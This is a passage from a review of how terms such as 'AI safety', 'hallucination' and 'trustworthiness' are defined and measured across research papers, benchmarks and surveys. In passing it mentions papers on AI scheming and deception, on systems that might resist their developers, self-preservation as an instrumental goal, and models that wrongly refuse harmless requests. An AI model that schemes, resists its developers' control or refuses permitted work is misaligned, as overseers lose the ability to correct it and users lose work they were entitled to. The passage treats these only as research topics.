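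Silva and Oduro also show how much the definition of "AI safety" matters by comparing their classification with the one in *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller's study of safety and ethics research. The two datasets share 4,317 papers. Of the 1,882 that Roytburg and Miller labelled as safety, Silva and Oduro's method put only 27.3% in that category. It put 31.0% under reliability and explainability and 32.1% under general machine learning. The two methods agreed on 81.1% of the ethics papers.

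The disagreement comes from different definitions of safety research. Roytburg and Miller include robustness, uncertainty and most work on explainability. Silva and Oduro count research on the misalignment, misuse and loss of control of highly capable systems, following the definition they find in AI companies' safety frameworks. Neither classification is wrong, but the resulting estimates of how much safety research exists can differ severalfold. This is some of the clearest evidence that the meaning of "AI safety" as the name of a field is unsettled, while that of "AI ethics" is somewhat more stable.

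Even this narrower category contains little direct work on catastrophe. Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) account for 72% of the 2,182 safety papers. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, are mainly about scheming and deception, biological risks, tests for dangerous capabilities, or controlling AI systems that might resist their developers. However, Silva and Oduro left out preprints and company reports, where researchers publish much of this work.

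### Who writes papers with whom

To find out how often safety and ethics researchers work together, Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 conference papers. A keyword search reduced these to 11,831, and a language model then removed papers whose main subject was neither safety nor ethics, leaving 6,442.

The second step was necessary because the keywords were unreliable. In a test on 225 hand-labelled papers, the safety list matched 41.3% of the papers it should have rejected, and the ethics list matched 56%. But Roytburg and Miller still used the keywords to decide which community each remaining paper belonged to. For example, "explainability" is on the safety list, so a paper about explaining to applicants why they were refused a loan would count at least partly as safety research.

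They then built a network linking authors who had written a paper together. They left out authors with only one paper, which reduced the network from 20,690 people to 4,564. Their main measure was homophily, the share of collaborations that join two members of the same community. It was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers.

The overall figure is higher than both of the others because a collaboration between the communities counts once in the overall figure but lowers the figure for each side. The three percentages are consistent with about 47 of every 100 collaborations joining two safety researchers, 36 joining two ethics researchers and 17 joining one of each. If the same people had chosen their partners at random, about half of the collaborations would still have stayed within one community, so only the difference between that and 83% needs explaining.

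Some of that difference arises because Roytburg and Miller labelled each author by the keywords in that author's papers. A joint paper's keywords count towards each co-author's label, which makes their labels more alike. So homophily would be somewhat high even if nobody cared which community a colleague belonged to. A better test would label authors by work they had done before they met, or by their university departments.

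Roytburg and Miller also studied what connects the two communities by finding the shortest chain of co-authors between pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of these chains. Roytburg and Miller then removed the best-connected authors, measured the network again, and compared the results with those from a network that had the same collaborations but randomly shuffled labels.

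| Authors removed | Collaborations within one community | Chains through the top 5% of authors | Same, with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| 100 | 85.8% | 81.8% | 77.5% |
| 200 | 89.7% | 50.8% | 47.5% |

They conclude from these results that the connection between safety and ethics is "extremely" fragile and depends on a few individuals. The last column makes this conclusion doubtful. When the labels are shuffled, almost as many chains run through the same authors, so nearly any division of these researchers into two groups would leave the groups connected by the same prolific people. The top 1% of authors lose all their chains once 100 people are removed, but this also happens with shuffled labels. The rise in homophily, from 83.1% to 89.7%, is better evidence that well-connected authors help to join the two communities.

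Within five steps, a chain of co-authors connects 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the researchers' labels are shuffled, which also supports a modest separation. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers are connected this way. By this measure, ethics researchers are slightly less connected to one another than to safety researchers, which does not fit well with the idea of two closed communities.

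Even a complete separation between the two groups would not show that they use words differently. They have different funders, university departments and conferences, and people tend to write papers with colleagues they meet. Roytburg and Miller think the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. Coauthorship does not show agreement on terms either, since an engineer and an ethicist could write a paper together without noticing that they mean different things by "fair".

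### Shared problems under different names

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined the content of 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 papers on AI safety, some of them from research laboratories. About 75% of the ethics papers never refer to AI safety, and 60% of the safety papers never refer to AI ethics. They used a language model to score the papers and concluded that 95.4% don't engage seriously with the other field. Their own scores at first agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores, so this check was not fully independent.

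Words about injustice, racial disparity and facial recognition appear almost only in the ethics papers, and words about catastrophic risk and backdoor attacks almost only in the safety papers. But when Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers by the risks they address, they found many of the same problems in both sets. Ethics researchers write about interaction between people and AI, for example, while safety researchers often study it as a "multi-agent system" in which some of the agents are human. A search for either group's term would miss much of the other group's work and make the groups look further apart than they are.

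Silva and Oduro found a case where word choice may have practical effects. Several papers report that filters for toxic language, and training meant to make models behave better, can harm speakers of African American English. Safety measures cause these harms, yet the papers describe them as problems of bias or fairness. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described the harm in safety terms. Someone searching for "safety" to find the side effects of safety measures would miss nearly all of these papers. Silva and Oduro coded only titles and abstracts, so their count doesn't show that safety researchers are unaware of this research.

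A search can also return far too many papers. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, searched the full text of papers from the same two ethics conferences and found 241 that contain "trustworthiness". After reading them, they kept only 43 for analysis. Many of the excluded papers mentioned trustworthiness without defining, measuring or modelling it, while others were excluded for different reasons, such as being literature reviews.

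Researchers can learn more by counting the words next to a term than by counting the term alone. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) does this for OpenAI's publications and website. In the company's early work, "policy" mostly had its reinforcement learning sense of a rule by which a system chooses its actions. Later it mostly referred to governance, as in "usage policy". "Safety" appeared five times as often on the website in 2023–2024 as before, and the phrases containing it changed from ones such as "safety gym environment", the name of a set of technical tests, to "safety security committee".

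A researcher can tell from the words near a term that a company has started to write about committees as well as experiments, but has to look at the tests to learn what the company would accept as proof that a model is safe.

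## Whether papers that share a term measure the same thing

Researchers can use the same term but measure different things. "Hallucination" is the best-documented case. The word usually refers to a language model's false but plausible statements, but researchers have also applied it to statements that a source document doesn't support, contradictions within an answer, and wrong answers in general. Two papers that each report a "hallucination rate" of 15% may therefore have counted largely different errors.

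### Four definitions of "hallucination"

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) sorts 91 papers by their definition of hallucination. These are the papers about text that had "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025.

| What the paper counts as a hallucination | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A confident or plausible factual error | 32 | 35% |
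| Any factual error, however tentative | 36 | 40% |
| Output unfaithful to a document the model was given | 19 | 21% |
| A contradiction within one response | 4 | 4% |

Some of this variety is justified. Researchers who study translation or summarisation have a source text, so they ask whether the output is faithful to it. A summary can be unfaithful by adding something true that isn't in the source, and the title of one of the 91 papers begins "Hallucinated but Factual!" But papers in the two largest groups often study similar tasks, such as answering factual questions, and the two groups' definitions differ on whether "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1987" is a hallucination when the year is wrong.

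Kim and colleagues argue that "hallucination" should be reserved for confident errors, because an expression of doubt warns the reader to check. They report that 23% of the 91 papers separate hallucination from uncertainty in their methods as well as their definitions, but this figure includes some papers that count any factual error as hallucination. Their lists show that, of the 32 papers that define hallucination as a confident error, 15 at least acknowledge the distinction, 7 use signs of the model's uncertainty as a stand-in for hallucination, and 10 treat all wrong answers alike.

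At most 15 of the 32 papers keep to their own definition, and probably fewer, since the 15 include any that mention the distinction without building it into their method. But the 7 papers that rely on uncertainty may be more consistent than they look. A model's answer can be false and unhedged even when its internal probabilities are spread over several answers, so researchers can use internal uncertainty to find confident errors. The clearest mismatch is in the 10 papers that treat all wrong answers alike, but even that classification depends on the reading of one team, Kim and colleagues, who give no measure of how consistently they sorted the papers.

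They also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers before telling them about the proposal. Of these, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only 4 had done so in their own work. This suggests the gap is due more to habit or convenience than to disagreement about meaning. However, 24 volunteers are a small sample, and people easily agree that a distinction matters when asked about it.

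Earlier audits found similar variety. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched fourteen databases for work published between January 2013 and October 2023. They retrieved about 3,750 records and found 333 that defined "hallucination" for language models. In machine translation alone, researchers had described hallucinations as "fluent but irrelevant", as "fluent but inadequate", and as abnormal and unrelated to the source. Around 2000, computer vision researchers used the word approvingly for a program that sharpened a blurry image by filling in plausible pixels.

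Definitions with different wording can still apply to the same sentences, so the 333 definitions are weaker evidence of inconsistent measurement than the 2026 audit, which also examined methods. They do show how widely the word had spread. Maleki and colleagues found hardly any definitions from before ChatGPT outside computer science.

Another audit, by Venkit and colleagues (2024), examined 103 papers on language processing and surveyed 171 practitioners, according to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026). It found that definitions of "hallucination" had drifted, and that researchers' definitions differed from how affected users experienced the problem. Kim and colleagues add that, in the same audit, the share of papers defining the term had fallen steadily since 2021 and about 40% of respondents preferred the word "fabrication".

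Replacing the word "hallucination" might not help much. Maleki and colleagues report an objection from psychiatry that the word is inaccurate, because AI has no senses, and that it stigmatises people with schizophrenia. They list alternatives including "confabulation", "delusion" and "fact fabrication", but the first two also come from mental health. "Confabulation" also already has more than one meaning in AI. The joint EU-US list uses it for false but plausible statements in general, while Kim and colleagues use it only for confident errors that persist however someone phrases the question.

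### What the definition does to an error rate

Suppose a hospital gives a language model its treatment guidelines and asks it 100 questions. The table shows invented results and how many answers count as failures under each of four definitions.

| What the model does | Answers | Confident error | Any factual error | Unfaithful to the guidelines | Anything but a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
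| Gives a right answer found in the guidelines | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives a right answer that isn't in the guidelines | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Confidently gives a wrong answer that isn't in the guidelines | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Confidently repeats an error from an outdated guideline | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Gives a wrong answer that isn't in the guidelines, but says it is unsure | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
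| Replies "I don't know" | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **Reported rate** | **100** | **13%** | **18%** | **23%** | **22%** |

One supplier could advertise a hallucination rate of 13% and another 23% for the same model. The definition also affects what counts as progress. If the developer trained the model to express doubt in 6 of its 13 confident errors, the rate of confident errors would fall to 7%, while the other three rates would stay the same. That might help a doctor who notices the warnings, but the model's answers would be no more accurate than before.

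Kim and colleagues produced a similar effect with two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They took factual questions that the models had answered wrongly and asked them again in different words, with different instructions and different settings for generating text. They then labelled each question as follows:

- A "semantic illusion" is a question that the model gets right in at least one of these attempts. The name comes from a puzzle that asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People often answer "two", although they know it was Noah.
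- A "confabulation" is a question that the model always gets wrong without ever expressing doubt.
- "Expressed uncertainty" is a question that the model never gets right but about which it expresses doubt at least once. By their definition, this is not a hallucination.

When no instruction invited the models to express doubt, only 2% of the wrongly answered questions were classed as expressed uncertainty. Adding an instruction that allowed the models to reply "I don't know" raised that share to 32%. The share classed as hallucinations therefore fell from 98% to 68%, although neither model had changed.

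Although they are writing about mismatches between definitions and measurements, their own labels don't quite match their definition. They define a hallucination as a confident incorrect response, but they label questions rather than responses. If a model answered the original question confidently and wrongly but replied "I don't know" to another version, the question would be dropped from the hallucination count. A model could also reply "I don't know" at first and answer correctly after a rephrasing, and the question would count as a semantic illusion, which they class as a hallucination. Part of the fall from 98% to 68% probably comes from this labelling rule.

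The distinction between the two kinds of hallucination seems useful for choosing a remedy. Kim and colleagues tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The methods that rely on uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected, but only 4% of the confabulations. At those rates, a method that detects 80 semantic illusions and 20 confabulations would correct about 25 of the 100 errors. If the proportions were reversed, it would correct about 9. A paper that reports only the total corrected could therefore make the method look good or bad depending on the questions it used.

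The researchers also found that detectors gave higher average "hallucination" scores to expressed uncertainty (0.61 out of 1) than to confabulations (0.54) or semantic illusions (0.43). If this pattern holds, some detectors may score well by flagging answers where the model has already admitted doubt. But scores varied between methods by 0.2 or more, which is larger than these gaps, and the two models were small even by the standards of the time. The result is a reason to report the categories separately, but it is only weak evidence about how today's best models behave.

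Müller and colleagues use "hallucination" for yet another kind of measurement. With their System Hallucination Scale, people rate a model's answers on ten statements about matters such as accuracy, sources and logic. A higher score means the answers seemed more reliable, so a reader who saw only the name could mistake a good result for a bad one. Müller and colleagues tested the scale with 193 people and emphasise that it does not detect hallucinations or estimate how often they occur. Nobody has yet compared its scores with an objective measure of hallucination.

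### Trustworthiness and trust

Hallucination researchers at least agree that they are studying a fault in a model's output, but trustworthiness researchers don't always agree on whether they are studying the system or its users. Mehrotra and colleagues selected 43 papers from the AI ethics conferences AIES and FAccT and grouped the papers' definitions into seven themes: transparency, auditing and compliance, the tendency to see AI as human-like, ethics and fairness, effects on society, technical reliability, and definitions borrowed from older models of trust or from NIST and ISO.

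Of the qualities in ISO's trustworthiness standard, transparency appears in 21 of the 43 papers, and accountability and explainability in 12 each. Robustness and security appear in 4 each, and safety and reliability in 3 each. This is almost the reverse of the Georgetown count, in which reliability was far more common than accountability. Ethics researchers and machine-learning researchers could both promise "trustworthy AI" while working on largely different qualities.

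Papers on trust in AI measure different things. Some have people rate how much they trust a system, and some record how often people accept its answers. Others calculate the system's accuracy, review ethical charters or examine its documentation. Mehrotra and colleagues object that this mixes up trust, a person's attitude, with trustworthiness, whether the system deserves that trust. Suppose radiologists accept 95% of a fracture classifier's answers because it presents them confidently. The 95% figure measures how much they rely on the classifier, but whether they should rely on it depends on how many fractures it misses, which the figure doesn't measure.

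According to the review, 34 of the 43 papers did not explicitly provide or adopt any way to verify or validate their claims about trustworthiness. By the review's definitions, verification requires objective evidence that a system has the specified qualities, and validation requires evidence from real conditions of use. About a third of the papers are normative and wouldn't be expected to include a test, but even if all of those are among the 34, roughly 20 of the 29 empirical papers still lacked verification or validation. The other 9 may also be an overcount, because surveys were the most common method the review counted as verification, and a survey can show that people consider a system trustworthy without showing that it is.

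### Whether benchmarks match their names

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Its name usually refers to a construct, such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness". *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models, to find out how well each paper connected its benchmark's score to the construct it named. The review started with 46,114 papers from six conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, a language model reduced them to 522, and 29 expert reviewers chose and read the final 445.

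| What the reviewers found | Share |
|---|---|
| The paper defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% of papers |
| The definition is contested | 47.8% of definitions |
| The paper offers evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% of papers |
| The paper uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% of papers |

Together, the first two rows imply that only about 41% of the papers gave a widely accepted definition. When the definition is contested, the benchmark's name is a poor guide to its contents. Using a contested definition isn't necessarily a mistake, since a term like "harmlessness" may have no agreed meaning. The 53.4% figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because Bean and colleagues counted fairly light evidence, including authors' suggestions that their design captured users' intentions better.

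Their example of a test that looks reasonable but can fall short is the AIME, an American mathematics exam. Students take it without a calculator, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on AIME questions is therefore poor evidence of how it would do with larger numbers. Most papers also lacked statistics that would help readers judge whether a difference between models was due to chance. On a test with 200 questions, a gap of two percentage points easily could be.

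The reviewers also sometimes read the same paper differently. Two people reviewed each of 46 papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.524. The percentages are therefore less precise than their decimal places suggest. They also cover no papers after 2024.

Researchers can find out whether two benchmarks with the same name rank models in the same order only by running the same models on both. Ren and colleagues made a similar comparison in *Safetywashing* (2024). They found that models' rankings on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with a score for general capability, according to the summary in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026). A developer could improve the "safety" score on such a benchmark just by training a more capable model.

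Desai and colleagues asked a broader question with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, of which 17 measure capabilities and 39 measure safety. They grouped benchmarks that claim to measure similar things under 11 concepts, such as "reasoning", "bias" and "refusal". They then compared the models' rankings on each pair of benchmarks, using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. ρ is 1 when two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. Suppose five models come 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 5th on one refusal benchmark. If they come 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th on another, the squared differences sum to 4 and ρ is 0.8. If they come 3rd, 5th, 1st, 4th and 2nd, the squared differences sum to 26 and ρ is −0.3. In that case, a buyer who wanted the model with the best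 "refusal" score would need to know which benchmark the score came from.

Results from benchmarks with the same name should agree with each other, and agree less with results from benchmarks for something else. Safety benchmark results often failed to agree with others for the same concept. Among capability benchmarks, results on a reasoning benchmark often agreed as strongly with those on knowledge benchmarks as with those on other reasoning benchmarks, so these tests may not measure distinct abilities despite their different names. Sometimes a test's format mattered more than its subject. For example, results from two multiple-choice tests of different concepts might agree more than those from a multiple-choice test and a free-response test of the same concept.

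BBQ is a question-answering benchmark for social bias, but models' rankings on its accuracy score matched their rankings on reasoning benchmarks better than their rankings on other bias benchmarks. A model probably has to understand a question to answer it correctly, so a model that reasons better could score higher without being less biased. Desai and colleagues note that this score is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases, so customers who read it as a measure of fairness may mainly be seeing how well the model reasons.

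Two benchmarks can correlate weakly even if both are good. One refusal test might check whether a model declines dangerous requests, and another whether it wrongly declines harmless ones. A very cautious model would do well on the first and badly on the second, and both results would be informative. Desai and colleagues accept this. Some of the weak correlations may also come from the broad headings they chose for grouping the benchmarks. For instance, they put "safety discrimination capabilities" and a "content safety dataset" together under "safety detection".

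Their results may seem to conflict with those in *Safetywashing*, but both can be correct if some safety benchmarks mainly track general capability while others measure something else. Safety benchmarks that disagree strongly with each other can't all track capability closely, because two benchmarks that each had a correlation of 0.9 with it would have a correlation of at least 0.62 with each other. If benchmarks are mixed in this way, a claim that models are getting "safer" would depend heavily on which ones a company chose to report.

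### Writing a definition that others can apply

Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025), in *Rigor in AI*, argue that AI researchers put too much of their effort into applying methods correctly and too little into choosing and explaining what they measure. They call the missing part "conceptual rigor" and divide it into conceptual clarity, conceptual systematisation and terminological rigour. Their own example is a researcher who wants to know whether a model "hallucinates". The hospital could apply their advice to a model that summarises patients' records:

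1. For conceptual clarity, the hospital would state which problem it is studying. It might choose claims in a summary that the patient's record doesn't support.
2. For systematisation, it would turn this idea into rules that fit the task. The rules would have to settle whether a true but unsupported claim counts, whether "possibly diabetic" counts when the record doesn't mention diabetes, and whether a sentence with two unsupported claims counts once or twice.
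3. For terminological rigour, it would choose a name that doesn't suggest something else. "Unsupported claims" is better than "hallucinations" here, because it doesn't imply that the model perceives anything or that every such claim is false.

The hospital would still have to test whether its measurement captures the problem. Olteanu and colleagues treat that test as a separate matter of method, which depends on first having a clear construct. They argue for their advice but report no experiment showing that researchers who follow it get better results. Whether it deserves priority over other work is another question. The same approach would help with the fracture classifier, which was robust under some definitions and not under others.

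Olteanu and colleagues ask only that researchers say which meaning they use and justify that choice. Kim and colleagues go further and want the whole field to define hallucination as confident error, which would leave out much of the work on translation and summarisation. Researchers could get most of the benefit of a common definition by publishing the separate counts, as in the invented table of 100 answers. Readers could then calculate the rate under any of the four definitions.

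### Testing whether readers agree

A definition that seems clear to its author can still be unclear to other people. One way to test it is to have two people apply it independently to the same material, for example by sorting 100 papers into those that are about AI safety and those that aren't.

| | Reader B says yes | Reader B says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reader A says yes** | 30 | 15 | 45 |
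| **Reader A says no** | 15 | 40 | 55 |
| **Total** | 45 | 55 | 100 |

They agree on 70 papers, but some of that agreement would happen by luck. Each reader says yes to 45% of the papers. If they chose those papers at random, both would say yes to 0.45 × 0.45 = 20.25% of them and both would say no to 0.55 × 0.55 = 30.25%. Chance alone therefore predicts agreement on 50.5%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the readers got beyond that:

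κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.39.

The readers achieved about 39% of the possible improvement over chance agreement. This figure is neither the share of papers they agreed on nor a measure of either reader's accuracy. With only 100 papers, the estimate is imprecise, and a plausible range is roughly 20% to 60%. The definition clearly gives some guidance, but which papers counted as "AI safety papers" would depend a lot on who sorted them. Both readers would report a total of 45, even though a third of the papers on each reader's list would be missing from the other's.

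Kappa also depends on how common the category is. Suppose both readers say yes to only 5 papers, both say no to 65, and each says yes to 15 that the other rejects. They still agree on 70%, but they would now agree on 68% by chance, so kappa falls to about 0.06. Nearly all their agreement is on papers that obviously have nothing to do with safety. For this reason, some researchers use other formulas. Bean and colleagues used the Brennan–Prediger version, which assumes that random answers would be spread evenly over the categories. It gives 0.40 for both invented cases, so their 0.524 isn't directly comparable with Cohen's kappa.

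The 30 disputed papers are more useful than the score. If most are about robustness to blurred images, the definition probably needs a rule about ordinary reliability. If they have nothing in common, the readers may have been careless, or the abstracts may contain too little information. If the readers understand the definition the same way but disagree about whether bias is a safety problem, rewriting the definition will force a choice that some researchers won't accept.

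In a study by Mehrotra and colleagues, three researchers separately coded a quarter of the trustworthiness papers, and their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.62. After about two months of discussing their differences and recoding papers, they reached 0.91. By then they had worked out together how to handle the difficult cases, so the higher figure shows that these three people had come to agree. Testing whether the written rules were clear enough for anyone else would require new readers who hadn't taken part in the discussions.

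## Surveys and experiments on how people use and hear the terms

The coders of the trustworthiness papers discussed these terms for months, but most people who write or read the terms never discuss them for that long. Researchers have surveyed people about what they mean by the terms, and have tested in experiments whether changing a word changes people's judgement.

### How researchers and policy documents defined AI in 2019

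*Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020) compared AI researchers' definitions of AI with those in policy documents, using a scheme from Russell and Norvig's textbook. Human-type definitions compare a machine with how people think or behave, while ideal-type definitions compare it with a standard of correctness, such as following the rules of logic or achieving a specified goal. A route planner that finds the shortest path is AI under an ideal-type definition, even though it doesn't find the path the way a person reading a map would.

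One study surveyed researchers twice in 2019, mostly through AI mailing lists. In the first survey, 98 researchers judged whether six technologies were based on AI. Of these, 93% said yes to Apple's assistant Siri, 80% to automatic number-plate readers and 74% to software that matches faces to police booking photos. Only 11% said yes to an infrared camera, and nobody did to binoculars. They were most divided on the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, which 60% considered AI-based. The researchers applied the word fairly consistently, but only 18 accepted an invitation to define it. Two members of the research team sorted these 18 definitions. They initially agreed on 56% of them and eventually classed 72% as ideal-type.

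The second survey tested the same preference more directly. When 86 researchers chose the best of four example definitions, 65% picked an ideal-type one.

Krafft and colleagues read 40 English-language policy documents from 2017 to 2019. Fifteen made recommendations about AI without defining it. Of the definitions in the rest, 57% were based on human thinking or behavior.

The difference is one of degree, and the numbers are small enough that chance could explain a good part of it. The comparison is also between individuals and institutions, since Krafft and colleagues didn't survey any officials, and some of the "policy" documents came from companies such as Microsoft. As a check, they searched the definitions for the word "human" and found it in 28% of the researchers' and 62% of the documents'. This test is crude, because the OECD definition they recommend to policymakers mentions "human-defined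 objectives" and so would count as human-type.

Krafft and colleagues worry that definitions that compare AI to humans steer regulation towards future machines. If a city required its departments to register every AI system and defined AI as technology that thinks like a person, the police might leave out their number-plate reader because it doesn't seem to think, while the council debated humanoid robots. Some of the same researchers had already found that city employees did not regard number-plate readers or booking-photo software as AI. Yet 83% of surveyed researchers considered oppression and discrimination relevant to AI, and 82% considered economic inequality relevant, all harms that existing systems can cause. Only 42% considered threats to humanity's existence relevant.

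However, a human-type definition needn't have this effect. One of the survey's examples, from the Alan Turing Institute, describes AI as making computers do things that require intelligence when people do them, which could easily cover reading number plates. Krafft and colleagues also didn't examine what any government went on to regulate. Their contrast is dated too, because in 2019 they could still call human-like AI hypothetical, but chatbots that converse and write are now ordinary products. The gap they measured has probably narrowed, because the OECD's definition has since spread widely.

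### What experts and the public say

*Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (Doyle, Tucci and colleagues, 2022) reports the first round of a Delphi study on trust in autonomous systems. In a Delphi study, researchers question a panel of experts over several rounds to see where they agree. Experts in engineering, computer science, medicine, aerospace and defence each gave their top three challenges in adopting AI and top three issues of trust. Doyle and colleagues sorted the resulting 248 concepts into 33 groups, named each group with a term from the answers, and published definitions of the 22 top-ranked terms.

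The panel supplied the terms, but Doyle and colleagues wrote the definitions from the literature, without the panel agreeing on them. In later rounds, the experts were to judge each term's importance and feasibility, not its meaning. The study is therefore evidence of what worries experts, but only indirect evidence of what they mean by the terms. Doyle and colleagues did find the literature inconsistent and often ambiguous. They describe the exact usage of "transparency" as unclear, and their entry for "robustness" covers distribution shift, adversarial images and poisoned training data. Their entry on predictability defines "unpredictability", presumably by mistake, as the ability to predict what an AI will do.

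Neither "safety" nor "accountability" is among the 22 terms, but the experts may still have cared about both. The list includes "system and/or model errors and failures", which many engineers would call a safety problem.

A more recent survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), measured whether AI experts knew the vocabulary of AI safety. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, mostly from academic researchers. A third of respondents had never heard of the "AI alignment problem" or had only heard of it. For 63%, the same was true of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. (The abstract reports that only 21% had heard of this term, but 37% said they knew at least a little about it.) However, 41% had also never heard of "Markov random fields",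 a standard topic in machine learning, or had only heard of them, so some of this unfamiliarity is normal for specialist terms.

The experts who worried least about catastrophic risk also knew the safety terms least. Field suggests that explaining the concepts better would help. But their lack of worry could equally explain why they knew the terms less well, since people who aren't worried have less reason to read about the subject.

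People's familiarity with a term is also weak evidence of what they mean by it. Two people could both say they know the alignment problem well while each uses "alignment" in a different one of the two senses Krueger distinguishes. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) calls the newer sense "task reliability".

Members of the public understand the terms in different ways. Krafft and colleagues cite a British survey by Cave and colleagues in which 622 people described AI. About a quarter equated it with robots, and 42% mentioned computers doing things such as learning or making decisions. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) sorted people's wishes for AI into categories. It put wishes for "safe" AI into a single category, about keeping people free from danger, though these wishes could refer to either current harms or existential risk. Five people mentioned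 Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, and one mentioned Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. An official who knew only how many people want "safe" AI could not tell whether they wanted better-tested medical software or limits on superhuman machines.

Survey questions can hide such differences. *From tools to thieves* (2025) asked roughly 13,000 people in the US to rate statements about AI, including "I believe that AI will be safe and secure to use". Someone who trusts a chatbot's advice but expects hackers to steal their conversations has no good way to answer. The researchers averaged ratings of this statement and two others, on accuracy and on benefit to most people, into a single index of trust. The index may be useful for tracking general attitudes, but it can't show what respondents understood by "safe".

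None of these surveys asked officials what they mean by "AI safety" or "trustworthy AI", although officials' understanding matters most for policy.

### Giving the same system different names

An experiment can show whether a word changes people's judgement. Researchers randomly assign people to groups that see different words, so any consistent difference between the groups should come from the words. A survey can't show this, because people who prefer different words differ in other ways too.

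*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments with English speakers, most of them British. In the first, 397 people each saw one of ten terms, such as "algorithm", "robot" or "decision support system", with no description of an actual system. They rated how familiar, complex, controllable, capable and human-like the thing seemed, and how clearly they could picture it.

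The choice of term explained 44% of the variation in familiarity, 36% in how easily people could picture the thing, 18% in perceived capability, and between 11% and 14% in each of the other three qualities. On a five-point scale, "artificial intelligence" scored 4.01 for capability and "sophisticated statistical model" scored 3.44. These effects are substantial, but they partly reflect the words' ordinary meanings. For example, people who find a computer easier to picture than an algorithm haven't been misled by terminology, because a computer is a physical object.

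The same participants also judged whether the thing the term described would do better or worse than a human at 13 tasks, including predicting the weather and diagnosing mental illness. The choice of term made no significant difference to these judgments. Langer and colleagues suggest that a comparison with humans may lead people to read every term as simply "not a human".

Their second experiment is more relevant to policy because the 622 participants read about a decision affecting someone. Each participant read one of two stories. In one, a call centre evaluates an employee called Chris from recordings of his calls. In the other, a factory assigns Chris a machine part to check. The decision-maker was called a manager or given one of six technical names, and the rest of the story stayed the same. The table gives average ratings of fairness and trust on a scale from 1 to 7, with 40 to 48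 people in each group.

| Who or what decides | Fairness of evaluation | Trust in evaluation | Fairness of assignment | Trust in assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 3.00 | 2.48 | 5.62 | 4.94 |
| Computer program | 3.15 | 2.66 | 5.91 | 5.28 |
| Robot | 3.38 | 3.04 | 5.67 | 5.14 |
| Automated system | 3.41 | 2.77 | 5.89 | 4.86 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 3.06 | 5.73 | 4.73 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 4.05 | 3.67 | 5.56 | 4.60 |
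| Manager | 5.80 | 4.61 | 5.96 | 5.38 |

For the evaluation, replacing "artificial intelligence" with "sophisticated statistical model" raised fairness ratings by 1.05 points and trust ratings by 1.19. These are increases of about 0.7 and 1.0 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures the typical spread of people's answers), which is large for a change of name. But these were the two most extreme names of the six, and "sophisticated" is also a compliment. The gap between "artificial intelligence" and plain "algorithm" was about half a standard deviation on both measures.

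The task affected ratings more than the name did. When the decision-maker was called "artificial intelligence", its fairness rating was 2.62 points higher for assigning work than for evaluating Chris. No name was reassuring in every setting. Of the six technical names, "sophisticated statistical model" had the best ratings for evaluating Chris and the worst for assigning his work. A company that chose a name for its effect in one setting could therefore harm itself in another.

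The names had no significant effect on procedural justice, which Langer and colleagues measured with seven questions about matters such as bias and the chance to appeal. They suspect that small effects cancelled out when they averaged the seven answers. The stories may also have contained so little information about appeals that the name gave people no basis for an answer.

The two stories came from a 2018 experiment by Min Kyung Lee, who found little difference between trust in an algorithm and trust in a manager when the decision was about assigning work. Langer and colleagues got the same result when they called the system a "computer program" or a "robot", but with the other four names, participants trusted it significantly less than a manager. The researchers conclude that the choice of word could decide whether a study replicates. But Lee's own word was "algorithm", one of those four,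 so something else, such as chance or a different group of participants, must explain at least part of the discrepancy.

### "Trustworthy" against "reliable"

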